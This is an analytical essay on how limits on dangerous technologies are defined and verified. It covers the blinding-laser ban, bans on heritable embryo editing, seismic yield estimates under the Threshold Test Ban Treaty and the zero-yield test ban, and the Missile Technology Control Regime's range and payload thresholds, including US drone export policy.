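In the early 1990s, it seemed that armies would soon be able to field lasers that permanently blinded soldiers. In 1995, governments added a fourth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The protocol bans the use and transfer of laser weapons that are, in the wording Scharre and Lamberth quote, "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", whether blinding is their only combat function or one of several.

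The drafters of the laser protocol avoided the gap that German lawyers had found in the Hague declaration, where a second purpose might take a shell outside the ban. Under the protocol, blinding need only be "one of" the weapon's functions. By contrast, the same convention's rules on incendiary weapons cover only those "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, and governments have argued ever since about which munitions this includes, as the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation of AWS* (2026) describes. White phosphorus burns people badly, but armies class it as a smoke-producing munition, so it generally falls outside the definition. Israel used it in populated parts of Gaza in 2008 and 2009.

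The words "specifically designed" and "permanent" also deliberately narrow the laser ban. Armies can still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even though a soldier who looks into one may lose his sight, because they are not designed for that. Dazzlers, which are lasers meant to blind someone for a short time, for example to stop a driver at a checkpoint, are legal because the effect is supposed to wear off. But how much light reaches the eye depends on power and distance, so a dazzler that is harmless at 200 metres might do lasting damage at 5. A government could build a very strong one and claim it was designed only to dazzle, and the protocol has no inspectors who could check.

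Even so, no army has fielded a laser for permanent blinding, although many could build one. Scharre and Lamberth argue that this is partly because the ban is so narrow. Armies gave up very little, since they kept their rangefinders as well as dazzlers, which can put an enemy out of action for a while with much less suffering.

The Lieber Institute commentary, which draws lessons for autonomous weapons, puts more weight on timing, arguing that the ban worked because states agreed on a clear line before the weapon became normal and before any army relied on it. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from this one case, and they overlap, since a weapon that nobody yet depends on is easy to give up. Scharre and Lamberth find it odd that the law forbids blinding a soldier whom it would permit another soldier to kill, and they accept that blinding lasers would have military value. The ban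 therefore constrains armies at least somewhat, though they gave up little. But no army has badly needed the weapon, so the ban's clean record is weak evidence about bans on weapons that would win battles.

### Editing embryos

Genome editing means changing DNA at a chosen place. When doctors edit a patient's blood cells to treat sickle-cell disease, the patient's children do not inherit the change. If they edit an embryo and use it to start a pregnancy, the child may carry the change in nearly every cell and pass it on. Many countries forbid this use, called heritable genome editing, but allow treatments that edit body cells. Britain also licenses laboratory research on edited embryos, provided that nobody places one in a womb.

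The usual rule therefore prohibits an act, the transfer of an edited embryo. Permitted and prohibited work may use identical editing tools. The rule is easier to apply than a test of intent because a regulator does not have to decide whether a researcher is sincere about his purposes. Violations are no easier to detect, however, because transferring an edited embryo looks like ordinary fertility treatment.

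In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had altered CCR5, a gene that helps HIV enter cells, to try to make the girls resistant to the virus. Chinese regulations already clearly prohibited this, but they set no specific criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in its own right. The births became public through journalists and He's own publicity, when it was too late to prevent them.

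In May 2025 the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy and two partner organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Many of their members work on treatments for body cells, so the moratorium would restrict little of their work and might protect their field from another scandal. It would greatly restrict a few new companies, such as Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, two American start-ups that announced in the same year that they would work on editing embryos to prevent inherited disease. Preventive had raised about $30 million and said that it would first study whether the technique could be made safe. The United States has no outright ban, but since 2015 Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

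Most couples who risk passing on a disease can have a fertility clinic test their embryos and transfer an unaffected one. This limits what they lose under the ban, much as dazzlers limit what armies lose under the ban on blinding lasers. A few couples cannot produce an unaffected embryo. They have the strongest claim to an exception, and a company that hoped to sell embryo editing more widely would probably start with them.

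## Measuring compliance with a limit: nuclear test yields

Under a numerical limit, nobody has to judge what a chemist or a fertility clinic intends, but somebody still has to measure the quantity. Under an arms treaty, that is often a rival thousands of kilometres away. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for more than a decade about whether Soviet tests had exceeded the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit of 150 kilotons, and much of the argument was about geology and statistics.

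### Why 150 kilotons

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. They had failed to agree on limits to their strategic forces and wanted something else to show for the summit. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts how the American figure doubled. The head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 before the Soviets could answer, after learning overnight from Washington that the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, would accept nothing lower.

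Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored compliance with any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think the Americans settled on 150 kilotons mostly because it would disrupt their own weapons programme least. The limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage. The United States could no longer conduct large underground tests in Nevada because earlier ones had caused damage in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union had an isolated Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya.

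The treaty required each side to test only at designated sites and to announce its tests in advance. The two sides were also to exchange geological data and the yields of two past explosions from each geologically distinct testing area, so that each could calibrate its instruments. But this exchange was to begin only on ratification, and did not take place until June 1988.

Bomb designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so a device meant to give 150 kilotons might give 160. The two governments therefore agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Americans called this the "whoops" clause. The allowance was sensible, but it put a small standard, which takes judgement to apply, inside a numerical rule. Nobody fixed a figure for "slight", and a foreign seismologist cannot tell whether a breach was unintended.

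### From a tremor to a yield

An underground explosion sends out P waves, which are pressure waves that travel through the body of the Earth much as sound travels through air. Stations around the world record the height of these waves, correct it for distance, and take a logarithm. The average is the explosion's seismic magnitude. Seismologists then compare the magnitudes of explosions whose yields they know and fit a line:

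magnitude = a + b log(yield)

The constant b shows how quickly magnitude rises with yield, and a depends heavily on the rock. For large explosions in hard rock at the Nevada test site, Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give a formula that rearranges to

magnitude = 3.96 + 0.8 log(yield in kilotons)

The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, and it absorbs much of the energy of a P wave. The rock under Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, so the same explosion produces a larger signal there. Evernden and Marsh put the difference, known as the bias, at 0.45 units of magnitude. For eastern Kazakhstan the line then becomes

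magnitude = 4.41 + 0.8 log(yield in kilotons)

By the 1980s the largest tests at Semipalatinsk reached a magnitude of about 6.2. The Nevada line converts this to a yield of about 630 kilotons, more than four times the limit, while the Kazakh line gives about 173 kilotons.

The yield is very sensitive to the correction, because a difference of 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimate by a third.

| Bias subtracted from a magnitude of 6.2 | Estimated yield |
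|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 173 kilotons |
| 0.50 | 150 kilotons |

American scientists had a warning of this in 1965, when the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

### What an honest test looks like

Even with the right constants, estimates scatter. In the 1970s and 1980s American officials usually described their method as accurate to within a factor of two at 95 per cent confidence. Suppose a country sets off many explosions of exactly 150 kilotons. About 95 in 100 of the estimates will then fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and two or three will be higher still. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, works out the ranges for this method and for two more accurate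 ones:

| Uncertainty factor | Half of the estimates fall between | 95 per cent fall between |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 118 and 191 kilotons | 75 and 300 kilotons |
| 1.5 | 130 and 173 kilotons | 100 and 225 kilotons |
| 1.3 | 138 and 164 kilotons | 115 and 195 kilotons |

About half of these legal tests will appear to break the limit, whichever method the monitors use. An estimate of 190 kilotons is therefore poor evidence of a violation. A better instrument reduces the scatter in the estimates but does not remove the problem.

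### The charge of cheating

When the two sides began observing the limit in the spring of 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring service started to report Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claim. In 1977 the service's scientific panel accepted that it had to correct for the rock, but it recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

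This choice is defensible for a warning system, since a missed violation may do more damage than a false alarm. It is much harder to defend as a basis for accusations, because it makes legal tests near the limit look illegal. Yet from 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

Evernden and Marsh replied that the government had used the wrong bias. They put the official figure at 0.2 and argued for 0.45, citing several kinds of evidence. Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock below Nevada, gave much lower yields for the same Soviet tests. P-wave travel times to a station at Semipalatinsk independently supported 0.45.

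A third check used the Central Intelligence Agency's estimates of Soviet warhead yields, which did not come from seismology. The agency estimated that the new missile warheads of the mid-1970s yielded 300 to 600 kilotons. A bias of 0.2 gave yields of 600 to 800 kilotons for five large tests on Novaya Zemlya before the limit began, a range that matched no known Soviet warhead. A bias of 0.35 to 0.4, which suited that site, gave yields of 300 to 500 kilotons.

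However, even the larger correction did not quite clear the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit. With it, the five biggest tests at Semipalatinsk since 1978 averaged about 175 kilotons, with individual estimates from about 155 to 195. Evernden and Marsh expected some other detail of the rock to explain the excess, and they saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. Another 0.05 of bias would account for the excess, as the first table shows.

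The Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar conclusion from the whole series of tests. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about the same number appeared to be over the limit. This is the pattern one would expect if both countries were complying.

These critics of the government were a fairly small and overlapping group. Van der Vink directed the congressional study before he wrote with Paine, and Evernden took part in its workshops. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations near Semipalatinsk with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. More telling support came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed nuclear weapons. Its treaty verification leader told the Senate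 in 1987 that the laboratory had also found no evidence of Soviet cheating.

### How much could a cheat hide?

The Reagan administration's public case relied heavily on the factor of two. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" be as large as 300. This was misleading, because if a country tested at 300 kilotons, the chance of an estimate of 150 or less would be about 1 in 40. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that the chance of this happening for two such tests in a row would be about 1 in 1,600.

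But as the study acknowledged, a country can exceed the limit without anyone being able to accuse it confidently, even if the estimate is above 150 kilotons. When estimates are uncertain by a factor of two, an accuser who wants to be wrong no more than about once in 40 times has to wait for an estimate above 300 kilotons. A test of 225 kilotons, 50% over the treaty limit, would produce such an estimate only about one time in five.

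Repeated testing makes this harder. If the errors are random, ten tests at 225 kilotons have only about a 10 per cent chance of producing no estimate above 300, and the estimates will visibly cluster around 225. The testing government can't choose the direction of a random error, and a test of 200 kilotons is as likely to be estimated at 250 as at 160.

Random errors average out over many tests, but an error in the bias affects every test at one site in the same direction. This is the critics' strongest argument. If the Americans had adopted a bias of 0.45 when the true figure was 0.31, a whole series of 225-kiloton tests would have looked like 150-kiloton tests. That error is only 0.14 units of magnitude, and the disputed values for the bias ranged from 0.2 to 0.45. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed most of the uncertainty about Soviet tests to errors of this kind, so its figure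 of 1 in 1,600 makes cheating look somewhat harder than it was.

The remedy was to calibrate the site with explosions of known yield. The treaty originally provided for this through an exchange of data, but with no independent check on the figures. A government that wanted to cheat could report a 220-kiloton calibration shot as 150, and all its later tests would look smaller than they were. Sceptics therefore had good reason to want more than the exchange of data.

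None of this was evidence that the Soviet Union had cheated. The American government used too small a bias, so it overestimated Soviet yields. In June 1988 the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and continued, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating". But being unable to verify compliance only left open whether the Soviets were violating the limit.

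### A cable in the ground

President Reagan proposed measuring yields with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom upwards, and instruments at the surface measure how quickly it shortens. A larger explosion drives the shock wave outwards faster, so the engineers can calculate the yield from these measurements.

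The administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons, if the rock was of a kind Americans had tested in before. It also described CORRTEX as a direct measurement, although the method depends on the surrounding rock, as seismology does. For a 150-kiloton test, misjudging the distance between bomb and cable by one metre changes the estimated yield by about 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismology could be about as accurate once it was calibrated for the Soviet site. CORRTEX could, however, provide the independent yields needed for that calibration.

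Officials also began to require greater accuracy. In 1974 the American government accepted a factor of two at 90 per cent confidence, which is a looser standard than the same factor at 95 per cent. By the late 1980s it required a factor of 1.3, which was also the accuracy the administration claimed for CORRTEX.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that this was deliberate. CORRTEX works only if inspectors know in advance where the bomb will be, so it is useless for catching secret tests. A long negotiation about it would improve a treaty that allowed testing but not one that banned it. They quote a deputy assistant secretary of defence, who had just left the government in 1988, on how opponents of a ban saw the matter: "The inherent limitations of CORRTEX are regarded as virtues". This is better evidence than their own suspicion because the official had worked on the policy, though it does not show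 that everyone who doubted the seismology did so in bad faith. Supporters of a full ban also had political reasons for delay. President Carter had set the 1974 treaty aside partly because its opponents in the Senate might attach conditions that would block a wider one.

In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. CORRTEX, the method the Americans preferred, measured the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was above the treaty limit. Soviet seismologists, measuring from far away, got 140 kilotons, the yield the Americans had planned. The American government said that the test had complied with the treaty, and the Soviet news agency TASS remarked on the irony. The two figures differ by less than a factor of 1.3, so neither method had failed. CORRTEX could lead to a public quarrel over a legal test just as easily as seismology could.

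The American government refused to publish the yield of the Soviet half of the experiment, even though the Soviet Union had agreed to its release. In 1989 a Soviet journal printed the yields of many past tests. Seismologists could compare four of them with records from Norway, and all four matched to within a factor of 1.3. The figures came from the Soviets and four tests are very few, but the match supported the view that seismology could measure yields from a distance. In February 1990 the American compliance report dropped the word "likely" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some breaches.

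The Senate unanimously consented to ratification of the treaty, with its long new protocol on verification, on 25 September 1990. The Soviet Union carried out its last test on 24 October, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force, so the protocol's rules never applied to a Soviet test.

### Large warheads, small tests

The limit clearly stopped tests far above 150 kilotons, since the seismic record shows none after 1976. It is more doubtful whether the limit constrained the weapons themselves.

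The two governments had left 21 months between signature and the start of the limit, and they used the time to test the next generation of warheads at full power. The American devices had yields two to seven times the coming limit. Livermore's director testified in 1987 that these tests had given his laboratory enough data to certify the warheads of the MX and Trident II missiles and the B83 bomb. The Americans assumed that the Soviets had done the same.

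After 1976, designers could test large weapons at reduced yield. A thermonuclear weapon has two stages. The primary, a fission bomb of perhaps 10 to 20 kilotons, sets off the secondary, which can supply most of the energy. Richard Wagner, a senior Pentagon official on atomic energy, explained in 1986 that the laboratories could get "reasonable assurance" that a weapon would work at full yield by testing the primary alone, or with an altered secondary that kept the total below 150 kilotons. More accurate missiles were also reducing the need for very large warheads.

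On the other hand, reasonable assurance is less than a full test provides. Another official account from the 1980s warned that secret Soviet tests of 300 to 450 kilotons would have real military value, which would make little sense if reduced-yield testing were just as good. Schlesinger's refusal to accept a lower limit in 1974 also suggests that the limit mattered. A limit of 75 kilotons would probably have hurt the laboratories more, which is a good reason to think that 150 did not hurt them very much. They still carried out about 220 American and 278 Soviet tests in the 14 years before ratification.

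### Zero as a threshold

A limit of zero, as in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, should remove most of these difficulties, because nobody has to estimate a yield or allow for slight breaches.

The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, however. Weapons laboratories squeeze plutonium with chemical explosives to study how it behaves, and some of its atoms split. In a subcritical experiment, each splitting atom causes, on average, fewer than one other to split, so the reaction dies away. In a supercritical experiment, the reaction grows, even if the scientists stop it after it has released only as much energy as a few grams of TNT. The United States treats a subcritical experiment as permitted and a supercritical one as an explosion. The distinction is clear in physics, but no distant instrument can show whether a very small experiment was subcritical or supercritical. If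 the negotiators had defined an explosion by the energy it released, the limit would have been slightly above zero, and the old problem of measuring yields would have remained.

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in 1992 and has carried out subcritical experiments since, according to TAG24's *US says ready to hold low-yield nuclear tests amid explosive China charges*. In an official report of April 2025, the US government accused Russia of going further by conducting supercritical tests after signing the treaty, according to RBC's *Как США со ссылкой на Россию и КНР обосновали мощность ядерных тестов* (2026). The US government repeats the accusation each year without specifying when, where or how Russia tested, so outsiders cannot assess it.

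The accusation against China is much more specific. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons (Fox News, *US nuclear testing debate reignites after State Dept alleges China nuclear test*). Another official, Christopher Yeaw, said instruments in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event near Lop Nur, the Chinese test site. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion (Tandon 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). China called the allegations "outright lies". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found no conclusive evidence of an explosion, and satellite images showed no unusual activity at the site.

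Pravda's *Rusko varuje USA pred obnovením jadrových testov, hovorí o hrozbe domino efektu* puts the event at about ten tonnes of TNT. But the American officials believe that China muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that this could shrink a signal by a factor of up to 70 at low frequencies and 7 to 10 at high ones, so a ten-tonne signal could come from a device of roughly ten to several hundred tonnes. As at Semipalatinsk, the yield analysts calculate from a given magnitude depends heavily on what they assume about conditions underground. Here they also have to show that a nuclear explosion took place.

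Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's monitoring organisation, said that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test, and that its network could observe only explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. Single stations can detect much smaller explosions at short range. In the late 1980s, a station in Kazakhstan clearly recorded a ten-tonne chemical explosion from 255 kilometres away. But mines and small earthquakes also produce signals of this size, so the source of a recorded signal still has to be identified. As part of its work on this problem, the United States blew up conventional explosives in a tunnel in autumn 2026 to imitate a muffled nuclear test (Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

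So the treaty's limit is zero, but outsiders can reliably detect only tests above roughly a few hundred tonnes. Yeaw concluded that this made the treaty "basically a fig leaf". Whether that is fair depends on how much a country can learn from very small tests. In a 1977 letter to a congressman, quoted by Evernden and Marsh, the weapons expert Harold Agnew doubted that testing below five or ten kilotons could do much to improve a strategic arsenal. If he was right, the ban still blocks the most valuable tests even if it misses the smallest. But he was discussing two countries that had already tested hundreds of weapons, and China has tested far fewer.

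The gap is still politically dangerous. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, noted that nobody was sure whether he meant explosions or missile flights. Yeaw answered that question in February 2026. He said the country was ready to conduct low-yield explosions to match those it alleged, and that the president would decide when. President Putin had already asked his officials for proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests. Schelling argued for "no gas" on the ground that the first use would be unmistakable. But if a government can break a ban without anyone being able to prove it, suspicion alone may lead its rivals to abandon the ban.

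Visible restraint remains impressive for now. Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026) counts more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature in 1996 and fewer than a dozen since. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*. It still sends data to Vienna from the 32 monitoring facilities on its territory, Floyd told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*.

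In November 2026 about 250 experts were in Namibia with 150 tonnes of equipment, practising how to inspect the site of a fictional nuclear test. An inspection team at Lop Nur could look for evidence that a distant seismometer cannot provide. But the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, which requires both the United States and China to ratify it.

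## Two parameters in one limit: missile range and payload

Unlike the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited a single quantity, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) limits two together, the distance a missile can fly (its range) and the mass it carries to its target (its payload). An engineer can trade some of one for more of the other, so a seller can truthfully describe a missile as under the limit even if the buyer could easily make it exceed the limit.

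Seven governments announced the regime in April 1987, and 35 countries now belong. It restricts exports but does not forbid members to build their own missiles. Each government applies the shared rules through its own export licences and makes the final decision on every sale. The regime is not a treaty and has no inspectors or penalties of its own.

The strictest rules cover Category I, which includes complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can deliver at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, along with major parts such as rocket stages. The guidelines, reprinted in MTCR (2017), call for "a strong presumption to deny" these exports regardless of their purpose, and allow them only on "rare occasions". They ban the export of factories that make Category I items. Category II contains smaller systems and many items with other uses, such as propellants and navigation equipment. Members judge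 these sales case by case, but they have agreed not to sell items that another member has refused to sell.

### Where the two numbers came from

*A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes a history of the negotiations by Richard Speier. In June 1983 a Pentagon working group wanted to define a "nuclear-capable" missile. A specialist at the Livermore weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest nuclear weapon a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg, and the group chose 500 kg for the payload. For the range, it looked at Korea, the most compact region to which such missiles might spread. Planners there would want to fire from well behind the border at targets well beyond it, which required a range of about 300 km.

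The group also proposed a third limit, on accuracy. It wanted to control missiles that would usually land within 10 km of their target, because a 20-kiloton bomb that missed a spread-out city by more than that would do much less damage. The final definition of Category I does not include an accuracy limit.

The limit is therefore a proxy for the ability to deliver a crude nuclear bomb over a useful distance. It was a fairly good proxy in 1987, when the Soviet Scud was the only widely sold ballistic missile that exceeded the limit.

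The proxy works much less well for other weapons. A nuclear bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material, but a chemical or biological weapon has no comparable minimum weight, as FAS's *Other Rocket and UAV Systems* explains. When the members extended the regime to these weapons in January 1993, they could not just lower the payload limit, because a great many ordinary missiles can carry a light payload. Category II now covers complete systems with a range of 300 km whatever their payload. The guidelines also apply the strong presumption of denial to any missile if the exporting government judges that the buyer intends it for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* points out that judging intent is harder and more subjective than measuring what a missile can do. This test of intent added a standard to the regime's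 rule, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention combines lists with a test of purpose.

### Lightening the warhead

A rocket's final speed depends on how much of its launch mass is fuel. Ignoring air resistance and gravity, the rocket equation gives

final speed = exhaust speed × ln(launch mass ÷ mass after the fuel is gone)

Over a few hundred kilometres, the range of a ballistic missile grows roughly with the square of this speed.

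A hypothetical missile has 2,500 kg of fuel and an empty mass of 700 kg, and its maker sells it as carrying 800 kg to 280 km. It weighs 4,000 kg at launch and 1,500 kg once the fuel is gone, a ratio of 2.67. If the buyer fits a 500 kg warhead instead, the ratio rises to 3.08, and the missile flies about 15 per cent faster and 32 per cent further, to 369 km.

| Payload | Mass ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|
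| 1,000 kg | 2.47 | 238 km |
| 800 kg | 2.67 | 280 km |
| 720 kg | 2.76 | 300 km |
| 500 kg | 3.08 | 369 km |
| 300 kg | 3.50 | 457 km |

These figures assume that air resistance and gravity reduce the missile's speed by the same proportion in each case. A real missile might also need ballast or new guidance settings to fly properly with a lighter warhead. The maker's figure of 280 km is true, but the missile still belongs in Category I because it can carry any payload from 500 to about 720 kg at least 300 km.

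The regime's technical list, MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), deals with this by telling governments to "take account of the ability to trade off 'range' and 'payload'". Governments must also calculate range assuming full fuel tanks and the trajectory that takes the missile furthest, and ignore operational restrictions, so a maker can't get under the limit by advising customers to fill the tank only halfway. FAS warns that a missile's inherent capability may differ considerably from the manufacturer's specifications.

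The same reasoning can restrict weapons that nobody wants to stop. Israel's Arrow 3 intercepts ballistic missiles, but in principle someone could turn its booster into an attacking missile. According to CSIS, the American government's interpretation of the regime blocked foreign sales of Arrow 3 for years, although Germany is now buying it. The essay calls this principle "peculiar", since an interceptor would be a very expensive way to obtain an ordinary missile.

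### Just under 300 kilometres

Designing to the limit means building a product that stays just within a threshold while keeping as much of the restricted capability as possible. Several well-known missiles have advertised ranges of 280 or 290 km, but they raise different problems.

China's M-11 is close to the invented missile above. The United States and China disputed its status in the early 1990s, largely over whether to judge the missile as sold or as its buyer might use it. Published estimates usually give it a range of just under 300 km with a payload of about 800 kg. The United States placed it in Category I because it would fly further with 500 kg, and imposed sanctions in 1991 over transfers to Pakistan. China, which is not a member of the regime, agreed in 1992 to follow its guidelines in return for an end to these sanctions, but held that the M-11 fell outside them. The United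 States imposed sanctions again in 1993. In a joint statement in October 1994, China accepted that a missile should be judged by its inherent capability, and the United States agreed to lift the new sanctions.

Russia advertises the Iskander-E, the export version of a ballistic missile, with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. Both numbers are just below the Category I thresholds, and trading one for the other can't raise both. A lighter warhead might take the missile past 300 km, but the payload would still be below 500 kg, which would put it in Category II. The Iskander-E could belong in Category I only if its maker had understated its range or payload. The 20 km and 20 kg that Russia gave up make almost no military difference, and 480 kg is still enough for the lightest bomb in the Livermore estimate. But the Russian army's version has a range of up to about 500 km, so foreign customers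 get considerably less range than they would without the limit.

BrahMos, a cruise missile that India developed with Russia, had an advertised range of 290 km and a warhead of 200 to 300 kg. The warhead was far too light for Category I, but a range of 300 km would have put the missile in Category II. India joined the regime in June 2016 and tested a longer-range version in March 2017. The developers had evidently kept the range short more because of export rules than because of technical limits.

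Members have also disagreed with each other about which missiles belong in Category I. In 1998 the United Arab Emirates ordered Black Shaheen, an export version of the British-French Storm Shadow cruise missile. The United States objected that it was a Category I missile, but Britain and France let the sale proceed. A cruise missile's range is especially easy to dispute because its jet engine burns more fuel near the ground, where the missile flies to avoid radar. A maker can quote the shorter, low-level range and still accurately describe how an air force would use the weapon. The MTCR annex now requires governments to calculate range using the most fuel-efficient flight profile.

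### What it stopped and what others sold

The regime has helped stop several missile and space-launch programmes. The Arms Control Association reports that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq gave up their joint Condor II ballistic missile, and that Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan shelved or ended missile or space-launch projects. Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed ballistic missiles partly to improve their chances of joining, since American policy required most new members to give up missiles above the limit. The United States made exceptions for Ukraine, which kept its Scuds in 1998, and for South Korea, which had been limited by agreement to a range of 180 km since 1979 but was allowed 300 km in 2001 and 800 km in 2012.

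Export controls were only part of the reason for this. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa also changed governments or nuclear policies around the time they gave up their missile projects, and the United States pressured several of these countries directly. But the controls did make missiles slower and more expensive to develop. In the CSIS essay, Tom Karako accepts that they did "tremendous good" in the early years. His view carries some weight because he wants the United States to abandon much of the regime.

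India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all deployed missiles with ranges above 1,000 km despite the Missile Technology Control Regime. India joined the regime only afterwards, and the other three never joined. North Korea became a leading exporter, and Iran has supplied missiles to armed groups in Lebanon and Yemen. Both have since supplied missiles to Russia, which has been a member since 1995. The regime doesn't prevent Russia from buying them because it restricts only members' exports.

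China is a mixed case. After years of American export restrictions and sanctions, it promised in 2000 not to help other countries build nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, and it later stopped selling complete missile systems. The members still rejected its application to join because Chinese companies were supplying sensitive technology to North Korea and others.

The regime worked best while its members controlled most of the technology that a new missile programme needed. It could delay countries that depended on imports, and for some of them a delay was enough. It could do much less about a determined government that learned to make missiles itself or bought them from another that had.

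### A missile rule for slow aircraft

The 500 kg and 300 km limit also applies to drones. The MQ-9 Reaper, a large propeller-driven American drone, can carry well over 500 kg for much more than 300 km, so it falls in Category I with ballistic missiles. An F-16 fighter can carry more and fly much faster, but the regime does not cover it because it has a pilot.

In March 2018 the United States proposed to treat drones that fly slower than 800 km/h as Category II. Ford (2020), in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, explains that this speed is below that of known cruise missiles and most advanced combat drones. Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, spent more than two years trying to persuade the other members, and the United States offered to lower the speed to 700 km/h and leave out stealth aircraft. Some members still would not agree, and the regime can change its rules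 only by consensus. On 24 July 2020 the United States adopted the 800 km/h test as its own interpretation of the existing rules. The State Department called this the use of "national discretion" in its announcement, *Trump Administration Approves Updated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Export Policy* (Ortagus, 2020).

Ford argued that the old limit no longer matched the danger, since slow drones were useful for surveillance and civilian work but posed little threat as nuclear delivery systems. In his view, refusing to sell them only left the market to countries outside the regime, which were less careful about their customers. He also argued that the policy broke no rule, because a presumption is not a prohibition. He compared it with the presumption of innocence, which a prosecutor can overcome with evidence.

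The first argument has some support. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) cites RAND studies that played down the risk of drones helping to spread nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and names China as a reported exporter of Category I drones. Experts and the press also named the United Arab Emirates, whose government denied exporting any. However, Turkey's Bayraktar TB2, the best-known drone that Ukraine flew in 2022 in place of American ones, does little to support Ford's case. Turkey has belonged to the regime since 1997, and the TB2 carries only about 150 kg, so Turkey could sell it without crossing the Category I line.

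The legal argument is weaker. A court overcomes the presumption of innocence for one defendant, using evidence about that defendant, whereas Ford's policy overcame the presumption of denial for a whole class of aircraft before anyone had applied to buy one. Officials would still examine every sale, but without the presumption. It is also hard to see how exports of an entire class could remain "rare occasions".

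Ford blamed some members for stalling and hinted that Russia was one of them. But in Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy*, Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a research institute, described "great and widespread opposition" among America's closest allies. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned in 2018 that an exception for drones could justify later exceptions for conventionally armed missiles, since armies increasingly used those in ordinary wars too.

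The next exception did include missiles, as well as space launchers. In January 2025 President Biden gave officials more freedom to approve Category I exports to certain partners. Van Diepen's *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* objects that other governments could claim the same national discretion and sell to America's adversaries, especially under the label of space technology. Supporters saw the change as correcting an old American mistake. CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch* argues that the United States had for decades treated a presumption of denial as a policy of denial. Both sides may be right, since the United States could have been stricter than the text required and still set a bad precedent by relaxing its policy.

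The 800 km/h test lasted about five years, until September 2025, when the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft (Kuramitsu, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, 2025). Al-Monitor's *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) reported that this opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s. The department said it still supported the Missile Technology Control Regime.

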